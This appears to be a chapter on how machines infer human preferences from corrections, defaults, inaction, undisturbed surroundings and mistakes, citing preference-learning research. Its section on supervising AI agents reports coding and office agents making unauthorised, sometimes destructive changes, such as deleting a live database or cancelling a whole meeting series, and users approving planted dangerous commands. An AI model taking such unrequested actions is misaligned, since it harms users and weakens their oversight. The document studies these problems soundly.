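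The researchers tested this with a simulated person and a robot heading for a goal near some lava. On one map, every available correction led through the lava, so the best response was to switch the robot off. The robot became more confident that lava was bad when it knew she could have corrected it than when it considered only her decision to switch it off. On another map, the best response was a correction. Because she corrected the robot when she could have switched it off, it learned that reaching the goal mattered to her. In both cases, considering the feedback she chose not to give lowered the robot's regret in new environments, and the advantage grew as β₀ increased.

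Assuming that a person chose the kind of feedback carefully can also do harm. When the simulated person picked at random but the robot made this assumption, the robot's beliefs were far off and its regret was high. If she chose even moderately well, a wrong guess about how well she chose (β₀) made little difference to the robot's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the assumption for people who choose badly between kinds of feedback.

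These tests did not involve real people, who have other reasons to choose one response over another. For example, someone may use the off switch because it is the only control she remembers. Jeon and colleagues mention that some kinds of feedback take more effort, and that their model could account for this. Unless it does, a robot might conclude that a tired person pressed a button because pushing its arm would not have been enough.

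### Sticking with the default

Designers often set a default, which is what will happen if a person does nothing. The best-known evidence about defaults comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically unless they opted out. Far more of them took part than when employees had to sign up. Many also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

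The employees' inaction therefore had opposite results under the two systems, so it can't have shown what they wanted under both. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out what someone can still infer. Suppose 40 out of 100 employees enrol when they have to sign up, and 85 out of 100 similar employees stay enrolled when they have to opt out. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default, 40 per cent would enrol under either system and 15 per cent would stay out under either. The other 45 per cent keep whichever default the company sets.

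The first two groups reveal a preference, and 73 per cent of them prefer to enrol. The choices of the remaining 45 per cent don't show whether they want a pension. Estimating their preferences requires either assuming that they resemble the others or correcting for the ways in which they differ. Finding out how large each group is also requires two defaults, because a machine that has offered only one can't distinguish an employee who wants the pension from one who hasn't opened the letter.

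The effect of a default can be much smaller when people are trying to answer a question. In *Bsmooth*, Gonçalves and Jagadish (2016) studied a film database that guesses what users' search terms mean, such as whether "Tom Hanks" is an actor or a character. A user who leaves the guess alone may agree with it or may not have bothered to change it. The researchers called the second possibility "laziness" and tried to measure it.

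Researchers paid ten workers to say what each of 62 search terms meant, with no answer preselected. Ten other workers then saw each term with the system's best guess preselected, which was right for about 60 per cent of the terms. For "Angelina Jolie", the correct answer got 71 per cent of the responses without a preselected answer and 80 per cent with one. Across all the terms, preselecting the best guess raised its share by 5.1 percentage points on average. Preselecting the system's worst guess instead raised that answer's share by 4.8 points.

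Gonçalves and Jagadish conclude that leaving an answer alone is nearly as good as choosing it. That is reasonable for their system, which combines many people's responses, but individual terms varied a lot around the average. Nobody who chose freely thought that "Forrest Gump" was a type of role, yet one worker in ten accepted that answer when the system preselected it, so the default probably accounts for every acceptance. A small bias matters most when the default is bad, because few people would have chosen it otherwise.

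The experiment may also underestimate laziness outside the laboratory. The workers were there to answer one question for ten cents, and the researchers asked them to describe their choices so that they would think about them. The comparison between the two tasks is also inexact, because workers could tick several answers in the first but only one in the second.

### People who supervise AI agents

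Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default. Users could also let it work without asking, and interrupt it if they saw something wrong. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 per cent.

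More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic infers that experienced users were still overseeing the agent, but had changed to letting it work and stepping in when something went wrong.

The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it looks. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she stops approving actions individually, she can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so she could interrupt more often even if she was paying less attention. The experienced users also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have differed from other users from the start.

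Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has made no mistake. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user was adding technical information or correcting something. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. A system that treated every interruption as disapproval would sometimes learn to avoid work that had gone well.

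People may also intervene less because the work has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Some of their silence probably reflected justified trust in Claude.

There is strong evidence, though, of inattention to individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of them. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in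 a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Such an approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and that users approve 97 per cent of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, an approval then lowers the probability that a command is dangerous from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. An approval given after 50 requests hardly changes the probability.

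The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been more careless. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the company has a commercial interest in longer sessions with fewer pauses. Even so, real users would have to differ greatly from the testers for these approvals to be good evidence of consent.

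People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks about something larger. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Approving a plan is therefore better evidence that a person has considered it, though Anthropic's figures don't show whether the rejected plans were the worse ones. Its two reports may also be consistent with each other because users can follow the general direction of the work while approving the separate steps with little thought.

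Consent to the general direction of a task doesn't cover every step. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and in which users had approved each action. In 6.3 per cent of them, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database. The users in these cases had passed up a chance to refuse, though flagged sessions aren't typical.

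Switching on automatic approval is more deliberate than clicking "yes" for the fiftieth time, and can reasonably be taken as a sign of some trust. It may also reflect fatigue. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted the automatic check because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards turning off permission checks altogether.

The evidence from this setting is now even weaker. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started with the automatic check instead of permission requests, unless the user has chosen otherwise. Before then, users had to change a setting to let the agent work without asking. Now a user whose agent works that way may simply have left the default alone.

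## What people have left undisturbed

Inaction can leave evidence in a person's surroundings that a machine may find long afterwards. Suppose a robot arrives in a house and sees a vase in a busy hallway. Nobody has told the robot about the vase, but for years people have carried shopping and ladders past it without knocking it over. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue that a robot can learn what people want from the state in which it finds their surroundings, because people have already arranged them to suit themselves.

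Inferring preferences from what people have left undisturbed is most useful for things that a designer forgets to mention. A reward function for a robot waiter might give 1 point for every dish it serves. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) points out that this waiter has no reason to keep dirt off the furniture or to avoid a cabinet of wine bottles when it is in a hurry. People forget to state such preferences because their homes already satisfy them.

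Software agents cause similar side effects in calendars and inboxes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks. In one example, an agent asked to cancel a single meeting cancels the whole series. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the agent made a change that the user hadn't authorised. More than half of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked what the user meant. Among runs where the request was clear and the agent completed it, 4.1 per cent still included an unauthorised change.

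### How much an intact vase shows

Suppose the robot considers two kinds of household. A careless one breaks the vase with probability 0.05 a day, and a careful one with probability 0.001. If the robot starts out thinking that both kinds are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(careful | intact after n days) = 0.999ⁿ / (0.999ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ)

| Days | Chance that a careless household's vase is intact | Chance that a careful household's vase is intact | Probability that the household is careful |
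|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If nobody ever passes the vase, neither household can break it, and the probability stays at 0.5 however long the vase stands there.

If people have been careful around a vase, the robot can infer that they want it whole, because being careful takes effort. Walking around a vase takes longer than walking through it, and people rarely take the longer route for no reason. But dust settles on the vase whatever the household wants, so the robot should not conclude that anybody likes dusty vases. To tell the two cases apart, the robot has to know that vases break easily, stay broken and gather dust by themselves.

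### Russell's case for leaving things alone

Russell gives his own version of the argument in his 2019 slides. A robot told to fetch coffee can infer that coffee is worth more than it had assumed, other things being equal. It still doesn't know how much its owner values everything else in the house, but that doesn't matter as long as it leaves those things unchanged. He argues that not interfering is usually good because the world is roughly in the stationary distribution that results from people acting on their preferences.

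A stationary distribution gives the share of time a system spends in each state in the long run. Suppose a floor lamp falls over on one day in a hundred. If the household minds, someone stands it up the next day with probability 0.9, and the lamp is upright about 99 per cent of the time. If nobody minds much and that probability is only 0.01, the lamp is upright half the time. Because people keep returning things to the states they like, a robot that arrives on an ordinary day will probably find most things as people want them. A random change will then probably make things worse.

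The lamp also provides evidence about preferences, but a fallen lamp is more informative than an upright one. With even priors, an upright lamp raises the probability that the household minds to only 0.66, while a lamp lying on the floor lowers it to 0.02.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

To turn the idea into an algorithm, Shah and colleagues imagine that a woman named Alice has been acting in a small grid world for T steps when the robot arrives. The robot sees only the state at that moment, s₀. It knows how the world works and which features might matter, such as the number of broken vases, but not the weights θ that Alice gives them. The likelihood of what it sees is a sum over every history that could have ended in s₀:

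P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(starting state) × Π P(action | state, θ) × P(next state | state, action)

The product Π runs over the steps of one history. For Alice's actions, the formula uses a version of the maximum-entropy model, which treats her as noisily rational. The vase calculation is a very simple case. Only one history, in which nobody broke the vase on any day, ends with the vase intact, so the sum has a single term.

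The algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable. It starts from a guess and works out how likely each history is, given that guess and the state the robot found. For each history, it calculates how the weights should change to make Alice's actions more probable. It averages these changes, counting more likely histories more heavily. Then it adjusts its guess and repeats.

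Jeon and colleagues fit this into their general formula by treating the state Alice left the room in as the option she chose. They ground that option in the set of all histories that end in that state, each equally likely.

A robot that maximised only the inferred reward would usually do nothing, because the state it found would score highest. Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred reward to the stated one:

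final reward = inferred reward + λ × stated reward

Suppose the robot loses 2 points of stated reward by walking around the vase and 3 points of inferred reward by breaking it. The robot then goes around the vase if λ (lambda), the weight on the stated reward, is below 1.5, and through it if λ is higher. The researchers tuned λ for each method they compared.

Another method centres the robot's prior over Alice's reward on the stated reward. This looks more principled, and it worked about as well. But it assumes that Alice's own reward is probably close to the one she gave the robot, even though she most likely gave the robot a task because she wanted something to change.

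### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others. The first had the robot follow the stated reward literally. The second penalized it for any difference between the current features of the world and those it had found on arrival. The third used relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. This penalizes the robot for changes that make other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

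| World | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full reward stated | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
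| Batteries, only the door stated | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the first world, Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in between. Three of the four robots go around the vase. The second world adds a toy train that runs on a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that is penalized for any change immediately steps on the train to stop it from changing position. The method that simulates the past gives the train's position no weight, because no preference about it would help explain what the robot found.

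In the apple world, the stated reward is zero everywhere. The robot finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started. Apples don't get into a basket by themselves, so the robot infers that she wants them there and picks more. The penalties can't produce this behaviour, but they weren't meant for giving a robot tasks.

The battery world is a fairer test of penalties. The train stops unless someone puts in a new battery every ten steps. Alice had two batteries, has already used one, and cannot get more. Both penalties count using the second battery as a side effect, so robots with either penalty let the train stop unless the stated reward mentions it. The robot that simulates the past infers that Alice wanted the train running and uses the battery. It also wrongly infers that she dislikes having batteries, because either preference would explain the missing one. Shah and Krasheninnikov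 give a household example of the problem with penalties. A robot that has to minimise its impact might buy coffee instead of making it, to avoid changing the water and the coffee maker.

The penalties do better with the far-away vase, which stands on the robot's route but nowhere near Alice's. The robot that simulates the past correctly infers almost nothing from it, as with the vase that nobody ever passes, and then walks through it. It does so because it plans with only its single best estimate of the weights, which gives a weight near zero both to features it has no evidence about and to features that don't matter. The Lavaland robots kept a range of possible weights and planned for the worst case, which would probably have saved this vase. Shah and colleagues wrote a version that samples from the full posterior, and they mention cautious planning as a possible use for it, but they didn't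 test it further because it was slower and noisier.

In these tests, the robot knew where Alice had started. When it treated every starting state as equally likely, it did not break the far-away vase, because some of the histories it considered would have taken her past it. Most of its other inferences became weaker, but it still behaved well. It also no longer inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets, which it had inferred in the first room only because most routes to her door crossed one.

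### How long has Alice been there?

The robot also has to assume a value for T, the time Alice has spent in the room. If the household in the vase example moved in 30 days ago, a robot that assumes 100 days will be 99 per cent sure that the household is careful, when it should be 82 per cent sure.

In the grid worlds, when the robot assumed that Alice had been there for too short a time, it could infer little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. When it assumed too long a time, it still learned what not to do but became worse at learning what to do. Two apples collected in five minutes suggest that Alice likes collecting apples, while two in a year suggest that she hardly cares. Assuming too long a time also caused problems in the battery world, where a robot that assumed 100 steps could explain what it saw only by supposing that Alice waited until the 98th to put the battery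 in, which fits no sensible preference.

Even with the wrong T, the robot did no worse than with the stated reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may be true only of their grid worlds, because in real life people make long plans and a robot may see only part of one. Their formula also treats the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's plans, so a robot that arrives while she is painting the living room might infer that she likes her furniture piled up under a sheet.

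### Simulating backwards

A computer can add up every possible history in a small grid, but a robot with continuously moving joints has too many histories for that. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead sample histories by starting from the observed state and simulating backwards in time. They train one neural network to predict the action that came just before a given state, and another to predict the state before that action. The algorithm then simulates forwards from where the backward simulation ended, using its current estimate of the reward. It raises the reward for features that are more common in the backward histories and lowers it for those more common in the forward ones.

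For example, suppose the machine finds an intact vase but currently believes that the owner wants it broken. The vase stays intact throughout the backward histories, but the simulated owner smashes it in the forward ones. The machine therefore lowers the reward it assigns to broken vases.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method, which they call Deep RLSP, on simulated robots. They trained an expert on the true reward, took one or more snapshots of it in action, and gave Deep RLSP only those. One comparison method simply rewarded the robot for resembling the snapshot. Another, called GAIL, imitates an expert, and for each snapshot it also received the expert's action and the next state. With a single snapshot, the average scores were:

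| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Resemble the snapshot | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| run forwards on two legs | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| run backwards on two legs | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| hop on one leg, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

With ten snapshots, Deep RLSP's score for running forwards rose to 6,917, about half the expert's. Each score is an average of only three runs, and the pendulum score had a standard error of 299, about what one good run and two failures would give.

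The simplest method beat Deep RLSP at running and hopping. A snapshot includes the speed of every joint, so a robot that copies it is already running. Simulating the past helps more when the state isn't itself the goal. When Lindner and colleagues repeated the grid-world tests, Deep RLSP behaved just like the original algorithm, while the simple method inferred that nobody should use up the batteries. Deep RLSP also learned from one snapshot to balance the running robot on its front leg. The robot sometimes fell over, but none of the simpler versions did nearly as well.

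When the researchers trained a robot for longer on the reward inferred from the balancing snapshot, the robot tended to fall over or do forward flips. An inferred reward that is good enough to guide a weak optimiser may therefore be a poor objective for a strong one.

These results show that the method can work outside small grids. They are weaker evidence that people's surroundings reveal what they want, because the snapshots came from software optimizing for a single known reward.

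### Shelves that real people arranged

Later research on tidying robots uses arrangements made by real people. *My House, My Rules* (2021) describes a system that observes how someone has arranged her home, then uses the choices of people with similar tastes to predict where she would put new objects. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected 432 arrangements of pantries, fridges, dressers and other storage from 72 people. These were more varied than arrangements based on the rules that earlier researchers had invented to stand in for users. Models that used both a person's earlier arrangements and the current contents of the shelves did better than models that used only one.

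A single arrangement can mislead a robot about what the person was trying to do. In one of Ramachandruni and Chernova's examples, a user puts the peanut butter on different shelves at different times, but prefers to keep it next to the bread. A robot that saw her shelves only once might conclude that she wants the peanut butter on a particular shelf and not learn that she wants it near the bread.

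In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) distinguish four reasons for putting something in a particular place: it fits best there, it is easy to reach, it belongs with the things around it, or most people would look for it there. Any of these could explain why a kettle is beside the sink, but they would lead to different places in a new kitchen, so the kettle's old position alone isn't enough to determine where a robot should unpack it.

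None of these systems works out what it took to produce an arrangement. They assume that objects are where people want them. That is reasonable when researchers have just asked people to arrange a shelf, but much less so in a home nobody has had time to tidy.

### A messy room and a breathable atmosphere

Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is evidence about Bob's preferences only if he had a chance to tidy up, just as an intact vase is evidence only if somebody could have broken it. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that Bob minds the mess, and thinks that on a free evening he would tidy with probability 0.7 if he minds and 0.1 if he doesn't. If it wrongly believes he has had three free evenings, its estimate that he minds drops to about 0.04. If it knows he has had none, the estimate stays at 0.5.

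People also live with many things they dislike and could never have changed, such as a motorway outside the window or a landlord's choice of carpet. In principle the algorithm can allow for this, because it considers only what Alice was able to do. But it assumes she was the only person acting. Lindner and colleagues point out that real surroundings result from many people acting at once, each limited by the others. The arrangement of a shared kitchen, for example, may mostly reflect the wishes of the housemate with the most say.

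The inference therefore favours the status quo, most strongly where the robot overestimates people's power to change things. A weekly meeting may stay on a calendar because everyone values it, or because nobody has got round to cancelling it, much as employees keep a default pension. This bias is fairly harmless in an agent that is only deciding whether to delete the meeting, since the meeting can easily be deleted later. It would do more harm in a machine that people had asked to improve their lives, because the machine would treat their long-standing problems as things they want to keep.

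The algorithm can also make the opposite error and miss something people want. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, and Shah and colleagues note that the atmosphere stays breathable in spite of what people do. Their algorithm would infer no preference for oxygen, and might even infer from the fuel people burn that they want more carbon dioxide. The researchers consider this a minor problem for household robots, but a potentially important one for more capable systems. Russell's rule of leaving other things unchanged would protect the oxygen, although his reason for the rule doesn't quite cover this case, since people evolved to breathe the air rather than changing it to suit their preferences.

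Finally, the inferred reward often conflicts with the task. If Alice's room is messy and she asks the robot to clean it, the inferred reward favours leaving the mess, so whether the robot cleans depends on how λ weights the inferred reward against the stated one. The robot might also abandon the task she gave it for one it has inferred, such as picking apples. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into what Alice was trying to do and what she was careful to preserve, so that the robot can keep only the second part. Observing several people might make this split possible, because people pursue different goals but mostly agree about not breaking vases.

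They also suggest that the robot could point out conflicts to Alice and ask her what to do. With the messy room, it may not need to ask. Her request is evidence that she doesn't want the mess, and a robot that treated it that way would revise what it had inferred from the state of the room, whereas adding the two rewards together leaves the mistaken inference in place.

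## Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol lost a match to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. During the match he played at least one move that guaranteed he would lose. Russell points out in *Human Compatible* that this doesn't mean Lee wanted to lose. He wanted to win, but nobody can look far enough ahead in Go to find the right move every time.

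That is obvious to anyone who knows what a championship match is, but it doesn't follow from the moves. A person's actions depend on both what she wants and how she chooses, and a machine observes only the actions. The noisily rational model allows for mistakes, but it treats them as random and mostly small. Many real mistakes are neither, and people often repeat them.

Suppose Harriet keeps leaving her umbrella on the train. A robot assumes that she is noisily rational, with β = 1, and considers two hypotheses, that keeping the umbrella is worth 2 points more to her than losing it, or that it is worth 2 points less. At first it gives the second a probability of one in a million. Each lost umbrella multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by about 7.4, so after ten losses the robot is 99.8 per cent sure that she prefers losing her umbrella to keeping it.

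### Opposite wants, same behaviour

A better model of Harriet would fix this, but the robot can't get one just by watching her, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, and it includes all of a person's skill, biases and bad habits. To learn what Harriet wants, the robot has to split her behaviour into a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function fits her behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what the robot has seen.

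Suppose Harriet takes her umbrella when it rains, leaves it at home when it is dry, and always forgets it on the train. Here are four explanations:

| | What she wants | How she chooses | How a robot would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 point for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | always takes the action with the highest reward | make sure the umbrella stays on the train |
| Opposite | −1 point for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | always takes the action with the lowest reward | hide the umbrella when it rains |
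| Indifferent | 0 points for everything | follows fixed habits, whatever the reward | it can't, since nothing matters to her |
| Forgetful | to stay dry and keep her umbrella | well at her front door, badly on the train | remind her |

All four explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so the robot can't determine which is right by watching her for longer or following her somewhere new, even though most people would give the last one. But if a machine already has an accurate model of how a person chooses, observing her in varied environments can remove much of the ambiguity about her reward.

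The robot also can't find a policy that is safe whichever explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, who studied machines that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward function consistent with Harriet's behaviour under which the robot's regret is at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

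When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann found that this preference favours the wrong explanations of what people want. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A machine therefore can't rely on simplicity to rule out even strange explanations, such as that a person perfectly pursues the opposite of what they want.

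Their argument starts from the fact that every explanation contains the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function shows what the person does. So no explanation can be much shorter than a plain description of the behaviour. The first three explanations of Harriet are barely longer than that description. The indifferent one, for instance, is a list of her habits plus a reward of zero. The forgetful explanation takes more code because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

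Suppose a description of everything Harriet does takes 1,000 bits, the indifferent explanation takes 1,010 and the forgetful one takes 1,050. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so the indifferent explanation starts out about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as probable as the forgetful one. Because both predict the same behaviour, no observation of Harriet will change that ratio.

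Simplicity also can't distinguish the right explanation from its exact opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of Harriet's reward function and another in front of her planner, they cancel out and her behaviour stays the same. The new explanation is only a few bits longer, but a robot that believed it would work against everything she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the wrong explanations are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the right explanation is more complicated, but they make a good case for it. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of what shoppers want would have to specify the size of this bias for each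 product. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

### What a machine has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. A machine also needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing fairly well, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must already make them, since they routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree.

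The noisily rational model makes one such assumption, that what a person does most often is what she wants most. Other researchers have assumed that people have particular biases, that they come reasonably close to getting what they want, or that their wants are already known in some situations. Each of these assumptions rules out the opposite and indifferent versions of Harriet, but each could be false of the real Harriet.

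Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision as well as what she decides. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a hand that only four tens can beat. She may want his money and have worked out from the odds that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have decided from his confident manner that he does have them. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell which it was, but only if they knew what each part of the procedure stood for.

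Language models may be able to supply some of the missing assumptions, because their training text includes many explanations of people's behaviour. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* describes a test in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov makes a poor move, and a language model has to judge whether he wants to win. In one version he is playing for prestige and a lot of money. In another he is playing his young daughter and trying to encourage her, and the model answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning. It also did reasonably well on a few other examples that people find obvious. This is promising because the model used the same kind of context that shows Lee Sedol wanted to win. But obvious examples can't test how well a model does when people disagree about whether something was a mistake,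 which is when a machine needs the most help.

The assumption matters even more once the machine can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertising. If shoppers buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert, a system that assumes they are rational will conclude that they really like it. But their purchases are also consistent with the advert having led them away from what they want.

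### Doughnuts and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allowed for two common human failings in their model of how people choose: false beliefs and inconsistency over time. For example, many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their minds and take the $100.

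Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + k × d, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55. A month in advance, the same two sums count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers the larger one.

Evans and colleagues imagined a woman named Alice who sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. A machine that assumed she was noisily rational would probably infer that she prefers doughnuts, and would have to treat her odd route as noise. Suppose instead that she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, dividing the value of each option by one plus the number of steps to it, and doesn't foresee that she will be tempted. Doughnuts are worth 6 to her. When she sets off, the doughnut shop is 3 steps away and the café is 5. She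 heads for the café only if its value divided by 6 is more than 6/4, so it must be worth more than 9. At the door of the doughnut shop, the café is still 2 steps away. She gives in only if its value divided by 3 is less than 6, so it must be worth less than 18. On these assumptions, she values the café between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the doughnuts.

Someone who does foresee the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. But a person might also take that route for other reasons, such as heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed. The model of Evans and colleagues allows for all these possibilities and uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's wants, beliefs and biases together.

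To test the model, the researchers asked people to explain the same walks. A group of 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information, and had seen her choose the café twice before, rated temptation as the best explanation. Without that background, people more often suggested that she had a false belief or preferred one shop to another, and the model ranked the explanations similarly.

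In the last experiment, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 people thought she did. This supports the idea that people don't simply equate what someone chooses most often with what she likes best. It only weakly supports this particular model, because the researchers' margin of error was 7 percentage points and people may have been evenly split. The walker was also fictional, so the experiment could compare the model only with people's guesses about what she liked.

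People who expect to be tempted also give evidence of what they want when they limit their own options. A rational model can't explain why Harriet would choose a café that serves only salad over one that serves salad and doughnuts. Milli showed that a machine that ignores temptation can't recover what a person wanted before she was tempted. A machine that accounts for temptation can learn this efficiently by asking her to compare whole menus, as long as she knows she will be tempted.

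### Learning biases from data

A machine that corrects for the wrong bias can do as much harm as one that corrects for none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes too late. He underestimated the work, as people usually do. If a machine explained his behaviour by hyperbolic discounting instead, it might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and then delete the paper so that he could enjoy writing it again.

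The researchers therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to predict a person's actions from a reward function and a map of her surroundings, then looked for the reward function that would make the network predict what she had done. They had to assume that she plans the same way in similar environments. They also had to assume either that the machine knows what she wants in some tasks or that she plans fairly well.

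They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with and without random noise. The machine inferred a reward function from their behaviour and then used it to plan. The table shows the average share of the possible reward it earned with the same kind of network each time.

| How the machine got its planner | Share of possible reward |
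|---|---|
| assumed that people are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| assumed that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| learned it, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| learned it, with no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without any assumption about how well people plan, 8,000 examples of their behaviour taught the machine almost nothing about what they wanted.

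Shah and colleagues were cautious about the better results, because the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the person was perfectly rational, a machine that used an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while one that had learned its planner from known rewards earned 86.9 per cent. They concluded that the imprecision lost more reward than learning about biases gained. But when the person was noisily rational, the exact planner's share fell to 8.7 per cent, while the learned planner earned 91.4 per cent.

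Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They collect examples of behaviour for which the reward is known, and train a network to infer the reward directly from the behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt to get the reward, so a person could point at what she wants. They prove that with enough data the method makes the best possible inference, provided people behave the same way during training and afterwards. It did almost as well as possible on the earlier grid-world test, and also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks with very poor demonstrations.

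Both methods work best when someone already knows what the people in the training examples want. Researchers can easily arrange this with simulated people, or with real people playing a game whose score the researchers set, but it is much harder to know what people want in ordinary life. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that researchers could ask people what they want, but the answers may be biased too. If the researchers were wrong about those biases, they couldn't tell from the data.

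### When mistakes reveal more

Chan and colleagues used simulated people for this reason, and found that someone who makes mistakes can reveal more about what she wants than someone who doesn't. In one of their examples, a driver has to merge between two cars. If she plans well, she merges the same way whether or not she likes driving fast. If she looks only a moment ahead, she merges when she doesn't care much about speed, but tries to overtake when she does. A machine that knows she is short-sighted can therefore learn from her driving how much she cares about speed, which it couldn't do here if she planned well.

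They tested this with four possible reward functions. The machine learned almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but a driver who planned three steps ahead taught it about as much as the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question.

Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always picks tea, whether she prefers it by 1 point or by 3. A noisily rational person with β = 1 picks tea 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so a machine that observes enough of her choices can estimate how strongly she prefers tea.

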